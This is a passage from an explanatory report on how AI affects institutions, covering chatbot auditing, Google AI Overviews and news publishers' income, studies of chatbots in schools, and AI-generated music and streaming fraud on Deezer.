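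A voter who asks a chatbot may get a wrong answer, as AI answers about the news often are. Participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so the voter would need to open the sources rather than trust a confident tone. Campaigns have also started publishing material designed for AI systems to find and repeat. A chatbot that checks a candidate's claims against the candidate's own website provides little independent verification.

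Velez and his co-authors propose having independent auditors regularly ask the main chatbots the same political questions and publish any changes in the answers. This could expose a company that secretly tries to persuade users, because the persuasion has to appear in what its chatbot writes. Auditing would be easiest if everyone received the same answers. If a chatbot adapts to each user's history, auditors would also need volunteers to share their real conversations.

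## AI answers and the income of news publishers

A voter who checks a politician's claim with a chatbot usually relies on journalists, because much of the answer comes from articles that newspapers and broadcasters paid to produce. Most people see such answers in Google Search. In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a version of its Gemini model, above the links on many American results pages, and it has since extended them to most of the world. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google figure of more than 2 billion users. Hartzog and Silbey include the press among the institutions they expect AI to destroy. AI's effect on the press is easiest to measure in publishers' income.

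### What a visit is worth

A news site usually earns money from a visit by showing ads. Advertisers pay a small amount each time one of their ads loads, and the price is normally quoted per thousand views. The visitor may also read a second article, sign up for a newsletter or eventually buy a subscription. Search engines bring many of these visitors for free. In return, publishers let Google copy their pages into its index.

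When an Overview answers a reader's question on the results page, she may never open the article, and the publisher then earns no advertising money from her even if the Overview cites the article. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited. Google still showed its own search ads on results pages with Overviews, sometimes above the Overview.

In an invented example, a news site gets 1 million visits a month from search and earns $30 from every thousand visits, or $30,000 a month. If search clicks fall by a third, the site loses $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, which is enough to pay two reporters $60,000 each. The site can't easily save the money elsewhere, since covering a trial takes a reporter just as long when fewer people read the story.

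The site may also lose subscribers. It has 4 million fewer visits over a year, and if one in 4,000 of those visits would have led to a $100 subscription, it loses another $100,000. The subscription loss could be much smaller, because people who only want a football score seldom subscribe.

### How often people click

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and about 18 per cent of searches produced an Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, compared what people did next:

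| Next action | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows Overviews more often for long searches and questions, and people might click less after those searches even without an Overview. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they don't claim that Overviews caused it. They collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so a few participants may have seen a different page from the one recorded.

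A later experiment gives better evidence that Overviews reduce clicks. The researchers write in ProMarket that they recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 to install a browser extension, which removed Overviews for a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, the appearance of an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 per cent. In Pew's data, people clicked about 47 per cent less often on pages with an Overview, so Overviews probably cause most of that gap.

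These percentages apply only to searches that produce an Overview. Suppose 18 per cent of searches produce one, and people click a link on 8 of every 100 results pages with an Overview and 15 of every 100 without. Total clicks then fall from 15 to about 13.7 per 100 searches, a loss of 8 per cent. Many publishers report losses several times larger, perhaps because Overviews are more common on the searches that used to lead to their sites, or because something else is also reducing their traffic.

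Xu and colleagues provide some evidence against the first explanation, at least for political news. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7 per cent of them. The rate was 64.7 per cent for searches phrased as questions but much lower for political topics. Publishers that answer practical questions, such as how to renew a passport, are probably more exposed than those that report on parliament.

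### Falling traffic and its causes

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia to separate the effect of Overviews from other trends. Google introduced Overviews in the United States in 2024 but began introducing them in the European Union only in early 2025. The researchers therefore compared search traffic to about half a million English articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French. After May 2024, the English versions lost about 5 per cent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the loss among people who saw Overviews was presumably larger.

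*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the referral measure used in this study. Google has also argued that Overviews help people find useful pages. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were relatively stable compared with a year earlier, but Google did not publish the data behind this. Her statement could be true even if news sites lost traffic, if people clicked more on forums and videos instead.

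The latest figures for publishers are much worse than those for Wikipedia. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat show that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's rate (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). The digital publisher Ziff Davis reported a fall of about 37 per cent (Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, November). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had dropped by as much as 89 per cent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89 per cent figure is a worst case, and DMG Media was asking the regulator to act.

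Some of the decline has little to do with AI. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that US visits to top news sites fell by 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026, but that period began in the month of a presidential election. Business Insider lost 55 per cent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 per cent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but more than two of those three years came before Google launched AI Overviews. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, points out that fewer people were typing in a newspaper's address or searching for it by name, and doesn't regard AI as the root cause.

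Total readership has also held up better than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a year with fewer elections. Links between pages on the same site and visits from emails and apps replaced some of the lost search traffic, according to Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). Small publishers lost the most search traffic, and they are the least able to build an app or a popular newsletter.

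Google also sends readers to news sites through Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* found that search and Discover together provided a share of traffic to 565 American and British news sites that barely changed between early 2019 and July 2025. But the University of Oxford reported that, across more than 2,500 sites, traffic from Discover fell by 21 per cent in the year to November 2025, while traffic from Google Search fell by 33 per cent.

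Overviews therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the loss, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it. There is also little direct evidence about the most recent year, when Google expanded AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. A fair test would use the Wikipedia study's method and compare similar news sites in places that received a new AI feature at different times.

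### Errors in answers about the news

People who read the summary instead of the article also depend on the summary's accuracy. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study of how AI assistants answered questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

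Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one per cent had significant sourcing problems, such as a claim attributed to a broadcaster that had never made it, and 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

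The BBC had tested the same four assistants on its own a few months earlier and found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, compared with 37 per cent in its part of the larger study. The assistants were evidently improving, and companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025. The broadcasters have a commercial interest in showing that AI is a poor substitute for their work, but they published their criteria and many of the errors were easy to verify.

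Xu and colleagues tested Overviews more recently, with a narrower standard. They broke the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and didn't address another 7 per cent, at least in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve. A claim can pass this test and still be false if the cited page is wrong, but Overviews tended to cite more credible websites than the ordinary results beside them did. Better sources did little to make the summaries more faithful.

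Errors in AI summaries can reduce readers' trust in a publisher as well as its income. BBC research found that when people notice a mistake in an AI summary of the news, they blame both the AI company and the news organisation cited, even though the news organisation can't correct the summary.

### Who gets news from chatbots

Far fewer people go to a chatbot for news than see AI summaries while searching. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys online news audiences every year, and its 2026 Digital News Report covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The share who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) calls these users a "small but growing share of the public". Press Gazette noted that the share did not rise in Britain or the United States.

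The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent of people who use chatbots for news trust what they read there, and only 4 per cent regularly click through to the original sources. Trust in news overall has fallen to 37 per cent, the lowest level in the survey's history. These figures do not show that the public trusts chatbots more than newspapers, because the 44 per cent covers only people who have chosen to use chatbots for news.

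Chatbots may also reach people who have stopped reading newspapers. Someone who finds an article on interest rates hard to follow can ask for a simpler explanation and follow up with more questions. If she would never have read the article, the publisher has lost nothing and she is better informed.

### Who pays for the reporting

A language model can summarise a council meeting only if somebody attended it or the council published a record. AI has begun to displace the press in delivering news but still depends on it to find things out. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that lower traffic could reduce publishers' incentive to produce the material that AI search needs. AI answers would then get worse, though perhaps not until publishers had already lost reporters.

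Publishers have complained about Google before, and the evidence often contradicted them. When Google News closed in Spain, for example, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, because people had used it to find articles. This evidence offers limited reassurance about Google's AI Overviews, which often give readers the information they would otherwise have clicked on an article to get.

By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, publishers should have implicit control over AI companies because the companies need reporting. But the companies need reporting in general much more than they need any one newspaper. If ten newspapers cover a court ruling and one blocks Google's AI, the AI's summary of the ruling will hardly change. A local paper is harder to replace if it is the only one covering a town council, though few people outside the town will search for its reporting.

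Publishers can also lose readers by refusing AI companies access to their pages. By late 2023, 48 per cent of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that publishers lost about 7 per cent of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. The loss is hard to explain, because AI tools sent publishers few readers at the time, and the paper doesn't establish a cause.

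### Licences and lawsuits

Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. In 2024, News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Deals of this size have gone mainly to large publishers with valuable archives and enough money to sue. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders for its January 2026 forecast, and at most a fifth expected substantial income from AI companies that year.

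Google has also begun to pay for material in its AI answers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a pilot that pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to the answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that some critics are sceptical. According to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026), the new deals prevent publishers from opting out of Google's AI features.

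If publishers are paid by how much their work contributes to AI answers, they could start writing to increase that contribution, which is only a proxy for the value of journalism. A simple page that answers a common question might appear in thousands of summaries, while a six-month investigation of a care home might appear in very few. Some newsrooms already test which formats AI tools cite most often. Advertising also favoured popular stories, so payment by contribution would not necessarily be worse.

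Other publishers have gone to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed its main copyright claims to proceed. The central issue, as in lawsuits by authors and musicians, is whether training counts as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. A publisher has a weaker case against an Overview that restates a story's facts in new words, because copyright protects the way a journalist writes a story but not the facts in it.

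Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, therefore relied on competition law when it sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It argued that Google uses its dominance in search to force publishers to supply content for its AI, since a site that blocked Google's crawler would disappear from search results. Abu-Fadel reported that publishers' legal challenges to Overviews had stalled by October 2026.

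### Opting out in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) addressed this problem in June 2026 with its *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which obliges Google to let publishers stay in ordinary search results while withholding their pages from Google's AI. The opt-out covers training and "grounding", in which a model bases an answer on pages it has just retrieved. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out. It must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features, and attribute that material clearly.

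Most of the rule was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. In June it began testing a switch that lets them withhold whole sites. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* confirms that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features and that opting out will not affect their ranking elsewhere. The British rule covers answers shown to users in Britain, though Google plans to offer the controls globally, according to Search Engine Journal.

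Publishers have been cautious about opting out. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in November, in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, that some, including the Daily Mail, wanted to see Google's click data before testing it. A publisher that opts out gives up few clicks if Pew's figure of 1 per cent still holds. But it may also gain little, because Google can build the same Overview from a rival's articles, and the searcher still has no need to click. All publishers might benefit if most of them opted out, but each has a reason to wait for others to do so first. Agreeing to opt out together could break competition law.

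The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. This seems most likely for publishers whose reporting Google can't find elsewhere. The rule doesn't require Google to pay publishers, although the CMA has said it may bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google breaks competition rules by paying publishers too little or setting unfair conditions for keeping their content out of AI summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*). Small publishers may not be able to wait if a decision takes several years.

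In 2023, Canada's parliament passed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead.

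## Chatbots in schools and universities

A student who gets the answer to a maths exercise from a chatbot misses the practice that the exercise was meant to provide. A reader who wants one fact loses much less by taking it from an AI summary instead of an article. Experiments with students also test Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI erodes expertise.

### Practising mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these experiments, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

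The researchers divided the classes into three groups for the practice period. One had only textbooks and notes. Another could use GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. For each problem, it also had the correct answer and a list of mistakes that teachers expected. These are the approximate average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades:

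| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. The tutor version more than doubled practice marks, and its design largely prevented the harm to exam marks, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had only books.

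A preprint of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines the cause of the harm. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice marks but not their marks on the matching exam problems, which suggests that it hadn't taught them false methods. Students' most common message was a request for the answer, and they had apparently copied whatever it gave them, right or wrong, without following the steps.

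One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A plain chatbot can just give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The tutor version had instructions to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. To answer, a student has to recall that the slopes are equal, which she will need to do in the exam.

A finished exercise used to be good evidence that a student had practised, because most students could finish it only by practising. Developers train general chatbots to give answers that people find helpful, and a student with a deadline will usually find a solution more helpful than a guiding question. The students in Turkey misjudged how the chatbots affected their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version thought it had improved their exam results.

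### After-school lessons in Nigeria

A World Bank programme in Benin City, Nigeria, got better results from a chatbot that also ran on GPT-4. The programme, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), offered twelve after-school English lessons over six weeks to students of about 15, chosen by lottery from volunteers at nine public schools. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot. A teacher gave them an opening prompt, written to make the chatbot act as a tutor, and walked around the room to keep them on task.

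Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who did not. That gain would put an average student ahead of about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The test covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and the gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations. The students who won a place also did better in their school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

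The comparison group had no extra lessons, so a teacher with a textbook might have achieved part of the gain. Only 759 of the 1,328 students in the lottery took the final test, and lottery winners were more likely to take it. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but it fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out the largest school. Students who already had better marks or came from better-off families gained more. *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, a World Bank paper by members of the team, acknowledges that the study can't isolate the chatbot's own effect or show whether the gains will last.

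In the Turkish experiment, every group practised for the same time, so it tested whether a chatbot improves on ordinary practice. The Nigerian programme gave the average participant about 13 extra hours of supervised study. Its success is a good reason to try such lessons where teachers are scarce, but it's weak evidence that students learn more from a chatbot than from other lessons of the same length.

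### Newer models and ordinary use

Models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes and can explain more clearly, which should make them better tutors, but they also make copying more rewarding. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning. Both models are now several generations old, so this finding does not settle how more capable models affect learning.

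*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of recent models as tutors, took place in summer 2026 with 2,383 students preparing for questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate courses. Some had an hour with an AI tutor, some an hour with an expert human tutor on a video call, and the rest watched unrelated videos. All then took a new test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points compared with the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. The average gain was statistically equivalent to that from human tutors overall and in mathematics, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions.

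The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor charges around $75 an hour. This difference is a strong argument for AI tutoring when a family can't afford any other kind. But the students took the test right after a single hour of tutoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered later or whether they would have continued with the tutoring.

Gains have been smaller over a whole school year. *One Click Away (2026)* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set up to coach students rather than give them answers. Students offered the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move an average student past about 3 per cent of her peers. Khanmigo may account for only part of this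 gain, since the exercises can help by themselves.

Most students use ordinary chatbots and decide for themselves how to use them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The half who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Across 14 other experiments, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations.

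The students who mainly asked for explanations were still ahead of the control group after a week, while those who had AI do the work for them were not. The second group probably had fewer than ten members, who may have cared less about the subject to begin with. Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the students who were given guidance or a tutor-like chatbot learned more. In one of the four, *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), Gallegos gave Chilean economics students a chatbot built for their course. Encouraging them to use it raised usage but not marks, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, whereas guidance on how to use it raised marks by 0.22 standard deviations.

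The most worrying results come from students who use AI at home for months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared how marks changed after students began using AI with how they changed among students who never used it. Homework marks rose by 18 per cent, and average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. The losses occurred mainly among the four-fifths of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam marks.

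These students were not randomly assigned to use AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that some may have started using it because their parents had left to find work elsewhere, which could have lowered their marks anyway. The paper argues that such shocks probably explain only a small part of the loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)*, which draws on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, also concludes that AI reduced study time and learning.

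Time spent studying probably explains much of the difference between these results and the gains among American undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same session, and the students who used AI studied for about as long as the rest, but wrote less and read more. A teenager who saves 19 minutes on an assignment at home doesn't have to spend them studying.

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found that AI didn't reduce learning on average, but mostly helped students who were already at an advantage. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot attempted more of them but did worse in the final exam.

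### What a grade is worth

An essay grade is meant to show universities and employers what a student can do. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, graders rated the essays of students who had AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of the control group. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, they did no better than the control group.

Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 understand the subject. Before chatbots, 36 of them and 6 of the other 60 earned a top grade for a take-home essay, so an employer could be 86 per cent sure that a student with a top grade understood the subject. With chatbots, 38 of the 40 and 42 of the 60 earn a top grade. The employer can now be only 48 per cent sure, little better than the 40 per cent chance for a student chosen at random. The students who know the subject lose most, because their grade no longer sets them apart. They also have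 less reason to work on the next essay.

Software that looks for AI-written text can't fully solve the problem of students using AI without permission. Contractor and Reyes used a leading detector, which flagged 86 per cent of the text from students who had AI do the work and 6.6 per cent of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI. Some students in the second group may have used it anyway, but a university that punished everyone the detector flagged would probably punish some innocent students.

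*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, which tested AI models on university courses in the early years of ChatGPT, recommended in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge. It advised teachers to assume that students will use AI when they work unsupervised. Some American professors have since brought back handwritten exams in "blue books", thin paper booklets that laptops had largely replaced. In 2025 the University of Sydney began to divide its assessments into two "lanes", one in which students work under supervision and teachers decide whether to allow AI, and another in which students may use it freely.

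Supervised exams protect grades from AI cheating, but they have drawbacks. A three-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a question for a month, and online courses often have nowhere to hold one. Exams also don't ensure that students learn. The Chinese students sat closed-book exams every month, and a single supervised exam decides who goes to college, yet most of those who used AI still seem to have let it do their homework. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, so students or teachers may be learning to limit the damage.

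A degree should lose less of its value than a single essay, because it combines dozens of grades, many from supervised exams, and also shows that the university chose to admit the student. If employers stop trusting grades, they could set their own tests or give more weight to the university's name. Giving more weight to the name would hurt able students at little-known universities, who depend on good grades to stand out.

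### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia is trying to give AI tutors to students across the country. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private companies, aims to prevent what Euronews (2026) calls "lazy AI use" and to train teachers to guide students. Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, reported that the students get special versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that use questions to lead them towards a solution.

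The programme is voluntary for schools. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told Irish legislators it reached 99 per cent of upper secondary schools and 20,000 students in its first year. Primary schools must wait for a study of its effects, because the organisers doubt that younger children have the critical thinking skills to use it.

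Students have been slower to join than schools. The learning app became available to all 20,000 students in late January 2026, and by March 7,700 had activated accounts, according to Apolitical, a network for public officials. Just under half of those students, or fewer than one in five overall, used it each week. In an earlier test with about 900 students, many liked being asked questions instead of receiving answers.

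These figures measure use, not learning. Apolitical reported that the first findings on learning were due later in 2026. In November Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, announced that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research had set out a similar timetable in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* before the programme began, so the expansion is not evidence that the app works.

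In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and an assistant made sure that students opened no other website, so those with the tutor version could not get the answer elsewhere, but an Estonian student who tires of the app's questions can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. Ivo Visak, who leads AI Leap, told Eesti Elu that trying to compete with those tools would be "a pointless effort". The programme's results may therefore depend less on the app than on whether teachers can persuade students to want the practice.

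### Whether universities survive

Hartzog and Silbey include universities among the institutions they expect AI to destroy. The experiments support part of their reasoning, since students who let AI do their work often learn less. But in the Turkish experiment, the same model did no measurable harm when given different instructions, so the harm depends partly on how the model is set up. A university can choose its own tools but has little control over the ones its students use at home.

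In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, the political scientist Kevin Munger expects universities to survive AI in altered form. He draws on a paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser, who argue that universities have lasted nearly a thousand years by reinventing themselves. Munger also argues that the online lecture courses of the 2010s would have replaced universities if all universities did was pass on information.

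Munger's main argument is that universities can work slowly. Tenured professors, who are very hard to fire, can spend decades measuring the same thing in the same way. Companies seldom have a reason to do this, and governments may cut the funding or interfere for political ends. Surveys of American voters and international data on democracy exist because academics kept collecting them. Munger thinks such work will become more valuable as AI speeds up everything else.

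The long history of universities is weaker evidence of their durability than it seems, because it is judged from the ones that survived. Revolutionary France, for example, abolished its universities in 1793. Munger also admits that today's Oxford has very little in common with the medieval one. A university could keep its name and buildings while its students learned little and employers could infer less from its degrees. Munger would then be right that the organisation had survived, but Hartzog and Silbey would also be right that the institution had been badly weakened.

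They agree more than their forecasts suggest. Munger believes that researchers become experts by designing studies and finding out where they were wrong, and that the published article is only what remains of that experience. An academic who has AI produce the article misses the experience, much as the Turkish students missed the practice. Academics already advance by publishing many papers, so he fears that professors will use AI to write far more than anyone can read.

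He is equally worried that professors will try to ban AI, which he compares to dockworkers resisting more efficient machines to protect their way of life. He would rather they let AI do the routine work and used their expertise to check the growing number of studies that amateurs produce with it. He also wants them to spend some of the time saved on reading one another's work. Many academics have told him privately that they barely read anything, because reading doesn't count towards tenure.

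## AI-made music and writing

The academics Munger describes write more than anyone can read, and music services now have a similar problem. Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a finished song within minutes. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take more than six months to play. Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to them.

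### Uploads and listening on Deezer

In January 2025 Deezer began checking new tracks with software that searches for traces AI generators leave in the audio. These traces are rare in real recordings, and people usually can't hear them. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer sells the software to other companies, so it benefits if these error rates look low. The software could also miss tracks from a new generator that leaves different traces. Deezer's count of AI tracks leaves out songs that people made with only some help from AI.

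AI tracks made up about 10 per cent of deliveries at the start, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*. The April figure comes from Deezer's *18% of all new music uploaded to streaming is fully AI-generated* (2025). The later figures in the table come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), its other announcements and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

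| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Other new tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% on peak days | 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has shown no clear trend, so AI tracks have evidently added to other music instead of replacing it. Growth in AI tracks may also have paused, since the October figures that Wendel (2026) published for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* are about the same as June's.

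People listen to very little of this music. AI tracks accounted for about 0.5 per cent of plays in late 2025 and between 1 and 3 per cent in 2026. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of all plays across its catalogue. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of plays and the 85 per cent rate still holds, people listening to AI music account for about 3 in every 1,000 plays.

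Sound quality doesn't seem to explain this. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and say which were AI-made. Deezer (2025) reported that 97 per cent failed. The result is less dramatic if failing meant getting any of the three wrong, because someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. But people did no better than that, so few of them can be avoiding AI music because of how it sounds.

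AI tracks have a low share of listening on Deezer partly because the service leaves them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. People might play AI tracks much more on a service that recommended them. Listeners do come across them elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their library, while 74 per cent of streaming users in a separate survey thought they had none. One AI track in a library of hundreds would still account for very little listening.

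Deezer's figures don't establish its conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, because they give the fraudulent share of plays, not of tracks. Suppose a fraudster uploads 50 tracks and has bots play each one 1,000 times, while hobbyists upload 950 tracks that get nine plays each. About 85 per cent of the plays are then fraudulent, but the fraudster uploaded only 5 per cent of the tracks.

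### How fake plays take money from musicians

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties "pro rata", as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Each service puts a share of its income into a pool and pays each artist according to their share of all plays. The pool depends on what subscribers and advertisers pay, so it doesn't grow when plays increase.

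In an invented example, a streaming service has €1 million to distribute in a month with 100 million plays, so each play earns one cent. A musician with 500,000 plays receives €5,000. If somebody uploads a million AI tracks and nobody plays them, she still receives €5,000. If the uploader then fraudulently uses bots to play those tracks 25 million times, the same €1 million has to cover 125 million plays. Each play now earns 0.8 cents, so the musician receives €4,000 and the uploader collects €200,000. If the service finds and removes 90% of the fake plays, she receives about €4,880.

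AI helps people commit streaming fraud by generating thousands of songs, so that they can spread fake plays thinly instead of drawing suspicion with millions of plays of one song that has no fans. American prosecutors described this method in 2024, when they charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) lists other tricks that work alongside it, such as impersonating real artists and uploading artificially short tracks.

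Musicians would also lose income if real listeners chose AI music. If subscribers in the example switched a tenth of their plays from human to AI tracks, and the musician lost the same proportion of her plays as other musicians, she would receive €4,500. Better fraud detection wouldn't help her, because the plays would be genuine. To protect her income, the service would have to pay less for AI tracks, a policy that 69 per cent of people in the 2025 survey favoured.

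Musicians on Deezer still lose very little income to AI music. If 3 in every 1,000 plays are genuine plays of AI music, a musician paid pro rata would lose about €15 out of €5,000, though Deezer uses a different formula meant to favour artists. Deezer also cites a study for CISAC, an association of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, which forecasts that almost a quarter of creators' income could be at risk by 2028. A loss that large would require a far larger change in listening than Deezer has recorded so far.

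### Stories that resemble one another

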